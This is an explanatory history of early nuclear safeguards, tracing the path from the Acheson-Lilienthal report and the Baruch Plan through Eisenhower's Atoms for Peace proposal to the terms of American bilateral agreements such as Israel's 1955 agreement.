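# Atoms for Peace and the American Role in Making Nuclear Safeguards

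## What are nuclear safeguards, and what had been tried before 1953?

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, reporting and inspection by which an outside body tries to detect whether nuclear material that a country has declared peaceful is going into weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based organisation in the United Nations family, now does most of this work. In December 1953 US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in his "Atoms for Peace" speech that governments share civilian nuclear technology through a new international agency. Over the next few years American officials offered other countries reactors and fuel if they accepted inspection, and led the talks that created the IAEA in 1957.

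The word "safeguards" predates the agency. According to Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, it first appeared in an official international document on 15 November 1945, when the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they would share their knowledge of the industrial uses of atomic energy once there were enforceable safeguards against its destructive use. *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* (Davenport, 2022) traces the concept to the same declaration. Nobody yet knew what such safeguards would consist of, and the next eight years were largely spent arguing about that question, which depends on some physics.

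### Why the same material serves a reactor and a bomb

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. A reactor holds the reaction at a steady rate, while a bomb lets it multiply until the material blows itself apart, in about a millionth of a second. Uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction, so all nuclear programmes, civil or military, start from it.

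Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, which splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. A bomb needs concentrated fissile material, and there are two ways to get it.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically the same, so a plant has to separate them by the tiny difference in their weight. During the war, the United States built up a method called gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers that each let through slightly more of the lighter isotope. Passing the gas through more barriers raises the share of uranium-235 from the few per cent used in power reactor fuel to the around 90 per cent used in bombs.

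The other way is to make plutonium in a reactor. Uranium-238 that absorbs a neutron turns into plutonium-239 within days. Plutonium-239 is also fissile, so any reactor with uranium fuel makes some fissile plutonium as it runs. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, ordinary chemistry can separate them. This separation, called reprocessing, is difficult mainly because used fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it by remote control from behind thick shielding.

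A country can make plutonium for a bomb without enriching uranium. Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at high speed, and uranium-238 captures many of them as they slow down. A moderator, a material with light nuclei such as graphite or heavy water, slows the neutrons quickly while absorbing few of them. Slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235, which makes up for its scarcity and lets the reactor run on natural uranium. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons for this, so reactors that use it as a moderator need enriched fuel. Britain made its first bomb, tested in 1952, with plutonium from graphite reactors burning natural uranium, according to *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, a chapter by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Britain's enrichment plant at Capenhurst started up later, between 1954 and 1957. A supplier that withholds enriched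 uranium therefore may not prevent a customer from making a bomb.

### What an inspector can check

An inspector has four main tools: records, measurements, seals and visits. The operator of a plant records the material that arrives, moves through and leaves, and the inspector compares these records with the government's reports. To check the records, the inspector weighs containers, takes samples and has a laboratory determine how much fissile material they hold. A seal on a container or reactor lid shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit. If no one has, the inspector does not need to measure the contents again. Visits let the inspector see whether the plant is doing what its operator has described.

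The accounts of a plant that handles uranium or plutonium in bulk never balance exactly, because some material sticks in pipes or leaves with the waste. Ozga cites a 1940s plant that could not account for 1.1 to 2 per cent of its flow each month. A thief who takes less than the usual loss is hard to notice. Better engineering can also make theft easier to hide, because an operator who cuts the real losses can go on reporting the old ones and keep the difference. Inspectors worked out the arithmetic for judging such gaps much later, when they came to inspect whole countries. All four tools are also limited to material and places the inspector knows about.

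### Buying up the ore

The first attempt at nuclear control relied on secrecy and buying up raw materials, without inspectors. In 1943 the United States and Britain agreed at Quebec not to share nuclear information with third parties without each other's consent. In June 1944 they set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up the world's uranium and thorium. Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, but a uranium-fuelled reactor can turn it into fissile material. The Trust estimated that by December 1945 its members controlled 97 per cent of world uranium output and 65 per cent of reserves.

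Other governments set conditions for cooperating. According to Ozga, Belgium, which controlled the richest known mine, in the Congo, asked in return for a share in the commercial use of its ore. Sweden accepted export controls and was willing to join an international arrangement, but it would not leave its uranium in the hands of two great powers. The attempt at a monopoly also assumed that uranium was scarce. It turned out to be common, and the United States had to give up the effort, as SIPRI recounts. In September 1944, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. The Soviet Union tested a bomb just under five years later.

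### The case against relying on inspection

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to work out how atomic energy might be controlled internationally. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, was its leading physicist. Their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants first looked for an inspection system that would provide security, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not provide it.

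The consultants' main reason was that peaceful and military nuclear work follow the same steps for much of the process. If a treaty let a country run a reactor for power but forbade it to put the plutonium in a bomb, an inspector would see a lawful plant making a dangerous material and would have to establish what the owner meant to do with it. The consultants thought this would put an impossible load on inspection as the industry grew. One diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists were working. Capable people would not want the job. An agency that did no research of its own would fall behind the technology and could hardly search for a factory that worked on a principle it had never heard of. Each country's suspicion of its neighbours would also give it a motive to cheat first.

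Barnard and colleagues proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium and thorium, run the mines, enrichment plants, plutonium-producing reactors and separation plants, and do all research on nuclear explosives. Any such plant in other hands would be illegal whatever its purpose, so finding one would be enough to raise the alarm. Under licence, countries could still use radioactive tracers and run small research reactors and some power reactors, which the consultants considered safe. The Authority would spread its own plants and stockpiles around the world to maintain a strategic balance among nations.

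Some of the technical premises did not last. The power reactors in the safe class were to run on "denatured" fuel, meaning uranium or plutonium mixed with other isotopes to spoil it for bombs. Within two weeks of publication, the State Department had to play this down. In a release of 9 April 1946 (reproduced by the teaching site Nuclear Policy 101, 2025), it estimated that building separation plants and undoing the mixing for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years, and it warned against relying on denaturing without assurance that no such plants existed. American scientists later dropped the idea of permanent denaturing. The consultants had also been wrong to assume that uranium was scarce. Both errors weakened their remedy, because fewer reactors counted as safe and secret mining was easier than they had thought. Their objection to inspection survives these errors,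 but it assumes a very high standard, protection against a surprise atomic attack by a great power. A system that fails that test might still serve a more modest purpose.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet objections

The financier Bernard Baruch took the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the international authority and added swift penalties for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Baruch thought speed mattered because a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need twelve months or less. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working effectively.

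Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, starting with a convention that would ban atomic weapons and require the destruction of all stocks within three months, with no verification beyond each country's own laws. In June 1947 the Soviet Union went further and proposed periodic inspection by an international commission, but plants would stay in national hands and the veto would remain. According to Ozga, the Soviet Union objected to the American plan because an authority with powers of ownership would breach national sovereignty and interfere in industries unrelated to atomic energy. It expected a Western majority to run the authority and feared that a finding against the Soviet Union could become a pretext for war, which made the veto a form of self-protection. It also objected that the United States would keep its bombs, and decide what to disclose,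 during a transition of no fixed length.

That last complaint had merit. The Americans wanted control proven before they disarmed, while the Soviets wanted disarmament first. On 1 July 1946, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. A fairer timetable probably would not have rescued the talks. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the matter closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible, or even desirable. Ozga finds little will to disarm in Washington either.

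The General Assembly endorsed the Western plan in November 1948, to no effect, and the Commission disbanded in January 1952. The world later adopted roughly the system that the Western majority had dismissed as weak, in which countries run their own plants and keep their own accounts of nuclear material, and inspectors visit.

### The secrecy law of 1946

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 while the diplomats were still talking. The act, also called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor, put fissile material and the plants that made it under government ownership, prohibited private exploitation and restricted the release of information to all other countries. It made no exception for Britain, which had been a partner in the wartime project and now continued its nuclear work alone.

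SIPRI judges that American secrecy and monopoly had "no demonstrable effect" on the Soviet weapons programme. A large effect was unlikely, since Soviet spies had been at work during the war and the Soviet Union was prospecting for uranium on a large scale by 1945. Secrecy had more effect in enrichment, where Washington refused to help Britain build a diffusion plant and Britain made slow progress on its own. The lead that the Act protected was therefore already uneven, weak in plutonium and stronger in enriched uranium. While the Act stood, it also prevented the United States from offering other countries the technology as an inducement to accept inspection.

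### What the Soviet bomb changed

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a plutonium device, in August 1949. Before then, a control system would have had little past production to account for outside the United States, and inspectors there would mainly have had to monitor new production. After the test, they would also have had to establish how much material the Soviet plants had already made and whether the Soviet government had declared all of it.

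American analysts studied how well anyone could reconstruct past production from the records and condition of a plant. Ozga reports an estimate of November 1953 for the US Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the American programme:

| Type of plant | Estimated margin of error for past production |
|---|---|
| Reactors | 5 to 20 per cent |
| Chemical separation plants | harder to verify than reactors; no figure |
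| Enrichment plants | verification nearly impossible |

Even the best of these is poor. If a country has made 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, an error of 5 to 20 per cent leaves 50 to 200 kilograms in doubt. The Nagasaki bomb held about 6 kilograms, so the country could hide enough for roughly 8 to 33 such bombs. The amount in doubt also grows with every year of production, while the amount needed for one bomb stays the same. Experts in the 1940s had warned that delay would have this effect. American officials believed that the Soviet Union could not have concealed a stockpile in 1946, but by the early 1950s they thought it would be relatively easy.

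Checking current production had meanwhile become easier. By Ozga's account, processing losses fell and became more predictable, and the cost of material accounting dropped by more than 90 percent. The Commission's analysts still considered the UN plan technically workable for everything made after it took full effect, but they could not make it cover earlier production. Gordon Dean, the Commission's chairman, conceded in March 1952 that technical methods could not give complete assurance. In November 1954 John Hall, its director of international affairs, called a control system aimed at abolishing nuclear weapons "unrealistic" and recommended abandoning the goal.

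American officials also had political doubts. In January 1950, Hickerson of the State Department objected to any ban that would rest largely on Soviet good faith (*Comments on Policy Planning Staff Draft Paper*, 1950). A few months later, the strategy paper NSC 68 addressed the military side of the same problem. According to a lecture by Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), its reasoning was that the danger point would come when the Soviet Union had 200 bombs, which American intelligence expected by mid-1954, and that a control plan that put off that date indefinitely would in effect require destroying every plant able to make fissile material in quantity.

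With full control out of reach, officials lowered the standard. In the Baruch years, many of them had held that a weak system was worse than none, because it would give the countries that obeyed it a false sense of security and leave them exposed to one that cheated. By 1950 they were weighing no control against "something different", and Ozga finds them settling on the view that some control was better than none. Part of the reason was that once the Soviet Union had the bomb, American concern shifted to the countries that might get it next. Past production was hardly a problem there, because a country that has made no plutonium has none to hide, and inspectors who arrive with its first reactor can keep full records from the start.

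The aim of inspection therefore shifted from prevention to warning. In the autumn of 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission considered a modified version of the UN plan that kept international ownership of fissile material and continuous inspection of plants. The Commission's experts no longer expected even that to prevent a country from diverting significant amounts, but they thought it would probably give warning of a serious diversion from peaceful plants.

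## How far ahead was the United States, and why did it offer to share?

When Eisenhower took office in January 1953, the United States was far ahead in some branches of nuclear technology and level or behind in others. Its bargaining power depended on the goods and skills it could provide that other countries could not yet. Its lead was widest in enriched uranium, for which buyers outside the Soviet bloc had no real alternative until the early 1970s. The figures below come mainly from Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), SIPRI, and a 1957 progress report to the National Security Council by the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

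| Item | United States | Nearest rivals | When a rival could supply others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | about 1,200 in 1952; 18,700 in 1960 | Soviet Union: about 50, then 1,700 | nobody sold them |
| Enriched uranium | more plant than its weapons needed | Soviet Union, enriching since about 1950; Britain from 1954–57 | Soviet allies in the 1950s; Western buyers from the early 1970s |
| Power reactors | 5-megawatt experimental plant running by early 1957; 60-megawatt plant due that year | Britain: 50-megawatt plant opened in 1956 | late 1950s |
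| Research reactors | on offer to friendly countries from late 1954 | Canada; Norway with the Netherlands; Soviet Union | mid-1950s |
| Uranium ore | the main Western buyer | Belgium, Canada, South Africa, Australia | already selling |
| Reprocessing | secret until 1955 | Britain, France, Soviet Union | France published its method in 1955 |
| Training | about 300 foreign students due in 1955 | Soviet Union | mid-1950s, mostly for its allies |

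### Enriched uranium

American diffusion plants could produce considerably more enriched uranium than the armed forces needed, so the United States could sell the surplus cheaply. When the nuclear powers later pledged material to the future IAEA, the United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20.

Washington also worked to keep this lead. In late 1954 France asked Britain for help with a diffusion plant like the one at Capenhurst. Early in 1955 the United States objected, citing the wartime Quebec agreement, and the talks collapsed, although Congress had already ended the atomic cooperation promised at Quebec. The six countries negotiating the Euratom treaty then considered a joint plant, but an American offer of cheap and plentiful enriched uranium discouraged them. France eventually built its own plant at Pierrelatte, which started up between 1964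 and 1967.

The United States sold enriched uranium but kept the enrichment process secret. According to SIPRI, it guarded the process because a national enrichment plant could give a country weapon-grade uranium and would also free it from dependence on American fuel. SIPRI concludes that the policy delayed the spread of enrichment but did not stop it.

### Reactors, ore, people and money

The United States had trouble showing that it led in power reactors. The Soviet Union had started a 5-megawatt plant at Obninsk in 1954, and Britain opened Calder Hall two years later. The first full-scale American plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, was still unfinished in early 1957.

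American officials disagreed about how advanced their country was in nuclear power. At a meeting of the National Security Council (1955) on 10 February 1955, Admiral Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said people generally thought it was more advanced than it was. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, thought it was more advanced than many realised. Eisenhower spoke of "our great lead" and did not want to give it up.

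Two years later the State Department and AEC were still answering the charge that the United States lagged. They argued that counting kilowatts was misleading because countries short of ordinary fuel had more reason to build early, and because the British and Soviet reactors made plutonium as well as electricity. The AEC was developing ten types of reactor, a wider range than anyone else.

The argument was self-serving, but later sales partly support it. A subsequent State Department progress report records that British firms sold large reactors to Italy and Japan, while an American firm won another project, SENN, against British, French and Canadian bids. In 1958 Euratom asked for American help with a programme of American-type reactors, which burned enriched fuel, and the State Department took the request as proof of American leadership. The American lead in reactors depended partly on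 the lead in fuel, because buyers of these reactors would need enriched uranium and the United States was the only large seller.

The United States had no monopoly on research reactors to begin with. Canada was operating a large one by the end of 1952. Norway and the Netherlands, neither of which had taken part in the wartime bomb project, had started one together at Kjeller in 1951, using seven tons of Norwegian heavy water. The United States was ahead in how many countries it could equip at once and in the enriched fuel it could supply with the reactors.

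The United States was the main Western buyer of uranium ore, but much of what it bought came from mines in other countries. American officials expected domestic output and foreign contracts to cover their needs through 1966, but these arrangements did not give them lasting control over foreign sellers.

Training was easier to expand. *Special Report on the U.S. Program to Develop Peaceful Uses* (1954) set out plans for a reactor school at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, more courses at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and help with research reactors and their fuel. Strauss told the Council that about 300 foreign students were coming and that the United States was giving interested countries enough books on the subject to fill 200 feet of shelves.

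Washington hesitated to use its financial advantage. The president's adviser Robert Cutler warned that most power reactors abroad would need an American subsidy, and Defense Secretary Charles Wilson repeatedly worried about the cost. Strauss answered that advanced countries such as Belgium would build with their own money and American advice. Cutler said the promise of cheap atomic power was "a cruel deception" for poorer countries. Eisenhower disagreed, citing the price of coal in Paris and the needs of the Andean countries, and told the Council to push ahead.

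### From the Oppenheimer panel to the speech

The offer to share began with a study of the Soviet threat. In April 1952 Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, appointed a panel on disarmament under Oppenheimer, which reported in January 1953. According to Nuclear Policy 101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), the panel reasoned that atomic bombs could decide a war only if one side delivered a great many. The Soviet Union might need between 600 and 15,000 to wreck the American economy beyond recovery, depending on American air defences. The panel therefore proposed cutting stockpiles and bomber fleets until neither side had to fear a sudden, decisive attack, a more modest aim than abolition. It thought any checks would have to be unintrusive, or Moscow would refuse them as it had refused the Baruch Plan.

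The panel also urged the president to be frank with the public about American production of fissile material and about Soviet strength. It feared that one side might misjudge the other and start a preventive war. Eisenhower had his staff draft speeches along these lines in an effort called Operation Candor. C. D. Jackson, a former magazine publisher who advised him on psychological warfare, led the drafting, but the early versions described little except catastrophe. Then, on 12 August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a much larger weapon, which American officials took for a hydrogen bomb.

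Within weeks Eisenhower had the idea of a bank of fissile material, to which both powers would contribute. Nuclear Policy 101 dates the idea to August and Fischer to September. It was attractive because the American stockpile was much larger than the Soviet one. If the United States had material for 1,200 bombs and the Soviet Union for 50, and each gave up enough for 40, the American stock would shrink by about 3 per cent and the Soviet stock by 80 per cent. Strauss suggested diluting the deposits in liquid, so that a thief would need a supertanker's load to make one bomb. He also warned that the bank would not postpone the danger for long, since hydrogen bombs need far less fissile material for the same explosive force.

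Eisenhower presented the plan to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, would contribute uranium and fissile material to an international atomic energy agency under the United Nations. The agency would store and guard the material and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity for regions short of power. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956) lists the four aims that Eisenhower set for it:

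- to encourage research into peaceful uses and make sure that material was available for it;
- to begin reducing the destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles;
- to show that the great powers cared more about human hopes than about armaments;
- to open a new channel for discussion between them.

Eisenhower said a great virtue of the plan was that countries could begin "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" of worldwide inspection. This was true of deposits. The agency could weigh what arrived without knowing how much a country had kept, which avoided the problem of past production that had defeated the earlier schemes. But once the agency sent material out to reactors, somebody would have to check what happened to it there. The speech did not explicitly mention safeguards, though the State Department later described the need for them as "at least implicit".

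### Moscow's objection

The bank needed Soviet material, so on 11 January 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles gave the Soviet ambassador a proposal for private talks. The Soviet government preferred to discuss an unconditional pledge not to use nuclear weapons, and on 19 January it asked that meetings alternate between the two subjects. In Berlin on 30 January, Molotov presented a draft pledge for five powers, including Communist China, which Dulles refused to recognise as a great power.

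On 19 March Washington sent an outline of the agency. Molotov answered in Geneva on 27 April with a note that mostly ignored the outline but raised two serious objections. The first was that countries would probably put too little material into the bank to reduce the supply for weapons. The second was that generating electricity from atomic energy on an industrial scale also produced material for weapons, so the programme would increase the world's stock of it.

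Molotov was right about the physics, since any uranium-fuelled reactor makes plutonium. Gerard Smith, who advised Dulles, recalled having to explain to him that Molotov was better informed than he was. Smith wrote that when the Soviets later asked how the Americans would stop such material from spreading, the best reply they had was that "ways could be found". The Americans gave much the same answer in their replies of 1 May and 9 July, adding that some peaceful uses involved no weapon-grade material. They also told the Soviets that they would go ahead with other countries if necessary.

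According to Nuclear Policy 101, Eisenhower and Strauss had thought about protecting material in the bank but not about the plutonium that power stations would make from it. A State Department study under Robert Bowie, the department's head of policy planning, now tried to correct this omission. It recommended that the agency run multinational fuel centres, so that developing countries would not separate plutonium or enrich uranium themselves. The proposal revived part of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan and was very ambitious for an agency that did not yet exist, at a time when only four countries had mastered either process.

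The two governments moved closer that autumn. On 22 September the Soviet government sent a note offering to examine American ideas on preventing diversion. On 3 November the Americans proposed a joint study by experts, and on 29 November the Soviets accepted, dropping their demand that a pledge on non-use come first. Soviet diplomats joined the talks on the agency's Statute the following July.

American officials eventually conceded Molotov's technical point. In 1957 the State Department and AEC noted that their stated objective was only to prevent the diversion of material that the United States supplied. Partly because of Soviet objections, they now thought it "equally if not more important" to control the material that customers produced with American fuel and equipment.

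### The Geneva conference of 1955

In Bermuda, days before the speech, Strauss had suggested an international scientific conference, which he thought would have propaganda value. According to Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* (2006), the physicist Isidor Rabi helped turn the idea into a real exchange of technical information. Talks with the British physicist John Cockcroft and others then made power reactors the conference's main subject. The British also proposed an exhibition, partly as a trade fair for possible customers.

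The United Nations held the conference in Geneva from 8 to 20 August 1955. It drew about 1,500 delegates and more than 1,000 papers. Soviet scientists met Western colleagues at a scientific meeting outside the Soviet Union for the first time since the war. The Americans displayed a small working reactor. To prepare for the new openness at home and abroad, the AEC had reviewed 25,000 technical reports by February 1956 and fully declassified about a third of them.

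France shared more than the originators of the idea had planned when it published the technology for recovering plutonium from used fuel, until then a closely guarded secret. Fischer attributes this to a mood of competitive disclosure and, probably, a wish to put pressure on the United States. Publication removed much of the value of American secrecy about reprocessing. Apart from bomb design, enrichment was the only major nuclear technology that stayed secret.

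Once the basic method of reprocessing had been published, the United States could no longer offer it as a favour or withhold it as a penalty. Reprocessing was still not easy, because a country needed a shielded plant and trained people to run it.

The conference was a chance to gather intelligence as well as share science. Krige quotes the secret appendix to a 1950 State Department study, which had recommended that American scientists gather information informally at international meetings. In Geneva they could judge their rivals' work and notice which subjects the rivals avoided. The conference also increased demand for nuclear technology. Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided, predicted controlled fusion within two decades, and many governments started nuclear programmes afterwards, though few yet understood the cost. By 1957 American officials were steering poorer countries towards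 basic science and the use of radioactive isotopes in medicine and agriculture, because power stations would take much longer than these countries had hoped.

### Why Washington made the offer

Disarmament by small steps explains the bank better than any other motive. The idea followed from the Oppenheimer panel's concern with a knockout blow, and Dulles still defended the programme to Congress in 1956 as a way of keeping the Soviet stockpile too small for one. But drawing down stockpiles also favoured American superiority. Eisenhower's aides suggested a contribution that the American stockpile could bear but the Soviets would find hard to match. Krige concludes that the plan was a means to military supremacy, not disarmament. The two readings overlap, because denying Moscow a knockout blow while keeping the American lead was both a form of arms control and an advantage for the United States.

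The American position also shifted with the audience. In 1954 the State Department repeatedly told Moscow that the proposal was not a disarmament plan, but in a 1957 joint report with the AEC it complained that the Soviet Union had rejected "the disarmament part" of the proposal. By then the American arsenal was growing fast, and there is little sign that anyone in Washington was prepared to let the bank slow it down. No offer of reactors would have persuaded the Soviet government to give up much of a stock it considered too small.

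There is plenty of evidence that propaganda was a motive, most of it from the officials themselves. The State Department's history credits the speech with countering a successful Soviet campaign to ban nuclear weapons. Jackson wanted to challenge what he saw as Moscow's near-monopoly on peace propaganda. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, told the National Security Council that the speech had transformed attitudes at the UN toward the United States. Krige also cites the outcry over the Bravo hydrogen bomb test, whose fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and dates the test to March 1953. It actually took place in March 1954, nearly three months after the speech, so it can help explain why Washington pressed on with the programme but not why Eisenhower proposed it.

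The government now had to keep its promise. Dulles told the Council in February 1955 that the country would be in a very serious position if the offer turned out to be "a dud and a bluff". He hoped the speeches would spur American reactor development to catch up with them.

The alliance-building motive is clearest in how officials judged the results. The State Department and AEC counted 43 bilateral agreements by early 1957 and said they were meant to tie uncommitted Asian countries to friendlier ones and to advance European integration. Turkey, a strong ally short of power, was among the first candidates. The results were mixed because India, and to a lesser degree Japan, did not want to depend on the United States. They and some European countries seemed to be planning their own sources of nuclear material, free of outside control.

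Commercial worries were another reason to share. Fischer reports that American companies were beginning to fear losing markets to the British and Canadians. At home, the AEC was struggling to interest private firms in a technology with poor economic prospects, and Krige shows how it used the race with the Soviet Union to persuade them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 relaxed secrecy for both American industry and foreign customers.

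An underlying reason for the offer was the fear that other countries would supply nuclear technology without conditions. Secrecy had not stopped the Soviet Union or Britain from developing the technology, and several European countries had programmes of their own. The fear was reasonable for reactors even in 1953, but not for enriched uranium, which no other country could supply to the West in quantity.

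Different motives explain different stages of the plan. The aim of disarmament explains the proposal for a bank of fissile material, but on 5 November 1954 Lodge told the General Assembly that, given the Soviet attitude, the agency might do better as a clearing house for requests than as a store of the material. The programme of reactors, fuel and training that went ahead is easier to explain by the wish for goodwill, allies and customers, and by the prospect of rival suppliers.

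### Three mechanisms of rivalry

*Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), by the political scientists Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller, offers a more general explanation. It treats each superpower as the head of a hierarchy of weaker states and identifies three ways one hierarchy can affect the other. In competitive shaming, one power's criticism damages its rival's standing and pushes the rival to change its behaviour. In outbidding, each power offers more to keep its followers or win new ones. In cooperation between hierarchies, the two leaders work together against a threat to the dominance of both.

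On their account, Soviet shaming motivated the United States to launch Atoms for Peace, and the Soviet Union then tried to outbid the American offer. They argue that the two countries later cooperated on the IAEA because nuclear sharing put their own positions at risk.

The shaming explanation fits the record well but is incomplete. The State Department's own history connects the speech to the Soviet campaign against nuclear weapons. But the Oppenheimer panel was worried about Soviet bombs, and the bank took shape just after the Soviet test of August 1953. Shaming explains why Eisenhower presented the plan as an appeal to world opinion better than it explains why the plan centered on the bank.

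The case for outbidding is weaker in the first years. The State Department and AEC saw the Soviet Union imitating the American bilateral programme, but they judged that it offered only isotopes and training to countries other than Yugoslavia, Egypt and those in the Communist bloc, and that these offers were no significant challenge. The large Soviet effort was in China, where between 1954 and 1957 Moscow helped with a research reactor, a cyclotron, uranium mining and training. The Wilson Center's *Between Aid and Restriction* ties the later expansion of this aid to Soviet domestic politics. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev nearly lost the leadership, Mao backed him, and help directly related to weapons followed. Competition with Washington may have contributed, but Khrushchev's need for Mao's support fits the timing better. Soviet outbidding grew over time, and by 1968 the Soviet Union had agreements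 with 26 countries.

The timing of Soviet aid to China is also a problem for the third mechanism. In 1957, the year the IAEA was founded, the Soviet Union, one of the agency's two main sponsors, was starting to help China build nuclear weapons. That same year, it gave an evasive answer when the United States asked about common safeguards for bilateral deals. The superpowers cooperated to create the agency, but the evidence that they were trying to restrain their followers this early is thin. SIPRI finds that Soviet export policy became much stricter after the break with China, and Fischer dates the superpowers' joint effort against the spread of nuclear weapons to the early 1960s. Cooperation to protect their dominance therefore describes the following decade better than the founding of the IAEA.

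### John Hall's case for going ahead

American officials confronted the risk of their own programme most directly in 1956, while preparing for the conference that would approve the Statute. Promoting reactors abroad conflicted with controlling the spread of weapons, since each reactor gave another country skills and material that it might use to build them. Nobody was sure that safeguards would work. Scientists discussed adding gamma-ray emitters to nuclear material to make it easier to track, and some estimates of the number of inspectors needed for a single plant were enormous.

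John Hall, the AEC's director of international affairs, asked whether the United States should then withdraw from Atoms for Peace. He answered no, because withdrawal would embarrass Eisenhower and the government without preventing the spread of weapons. As Fischer summarises the American view, it would merely leave the field to suppliers who worried less about diversion. The task was to continue the program while keeping the spread as small as possible.

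This argument was strong for reactors, because Britain and Canada had designs that ran on natural uranium. A customer whom the United States turned away could go elsewhere and still end up with plutonium. The argument was weaker for enriched uranium, because no other supplier could have replaced the United States in the West for years. Even so, refusing to supply enriched uranium might have pushed customers towards natural-uranium reactors, and the United States had less control over their fuel.

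Hall's argument also assumed that the other suppliers would ask for little. Fischer agrees that no other country wanted to lead on controls in these years and that several European governments resisted them. By early 1957, however, Canada had told countries seeking its uranium that it would require safeguards, a step the State Department and AEC said it took on its own initiative. Britain had also put provisions comparable to the American ones into its draft agreements with West Germany and Japan.

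## What did a country have to accept to receive American nuclear help?

In 1955, a country that wanted an American research reactor had to promise to use it only for peaceful purposes. It also had to lease the fuel and return it after use, keep records, and let American officials visit. From 1956, a country that wanted a power reactor had to accept much broader inspection. The United States and the recipient country wrote these terms into an agreement for cooperation, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required before any major nuclear export.

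### What the Act of 1954 required

The Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on reactors, so American companies could build them under licence and sell them abroad. But until 1964 only the government could own enriched uranium in the United States. A foreign customer could therefore order a reactor from a company but had to get the fuel from the AEC.

Section 123 of the Act set the conditions. A paper read to American international lawyers, *The United States Bilateral Agreements for Co-operation* (1957), gives the original wording. Each agreement had to state its terms, duration and scope, and the other government had to guarantee three things:

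- that it would maintain the security safeguards and standards set out in the agreement;
- that it would not use the material it received for atomic weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose;
- that it would not pass on material or secret data to unauthorised persons or to other countries, except as the agreement allowed.

The president then had to determine in writing that the agreement would promote the common defence and security without putting them at unreasonable risk. Finally, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the programme for Congress, had to have the agreement before it for 30 days while Congress was in session, but Congress did not have to vote on it.

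The section left negotiators to decide what the "safeguards" would be and did not mention inspection. Its ban on military use covered only the material the United States transferred, not the plutonium a customer might make with it. Congress did not require customers without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material until 1978, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

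### Israel's agreement, clause by clause

Turkey was the first country to reach an agreement under the new Act. Eisenhower approved the proposed agreement on 3 May (*Statement by the President on Approving a Proposed Agreement With Turkey*, 1955). The AEC would lease Turkey up to 6 kilograms of uranium-235, out of 100 kilograms set aside for research abroad. The two governments signed the agreement on 10 June, and it took effect the same day (State Department, *Atomic energy cooperation for civil uses*, 1955).

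Israel signed an agreement for the same quantity on 12 July, and the United Nations' *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (1955) reproduces it in full. The agreement Argentina signed 17 days later, printed in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1956), has nearly the same wording, so American officials evidently worked from a standard form.

Under the Israeli agreement, the AEC leased the fuel and kept ownership of it. Israel could hold up to 6 kilograms of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to at most 20 per cent. The AEC could supply more if needed to keep a reactor running while used fuel cooled or was on its way back. Israel had to return the used fuel and could not change its form or content first unless the AEC agreed. Without the AEC's consent, Israel could not reprocess the fuel, so any plutonium in it would go back to the United States.

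Israel guaranteed that it would not use anything it received for military purposes. It could pass an item to another country only if the AEC consented and that country had its own agreement with the United States covering the transfer. The AEC would not share classified information or supply equipment that would reveal it.

Israel also had to record the reactor's power levels and how much fuel it burned, and report on both every year. If the AEC asked, Israel had to let American representatives "observe from time to time" the leased fuel and the reactor's performance. This right covered only that fuel and that reactor, so it gave the United States no access to the larger reactor that Israel later built at Dimona with French help.

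When the five-year agreement expired, Israel had to ship all the leased fuel back at its own expense. No clause specified whether the promise of peaceful use would still apply to the reactor after that.

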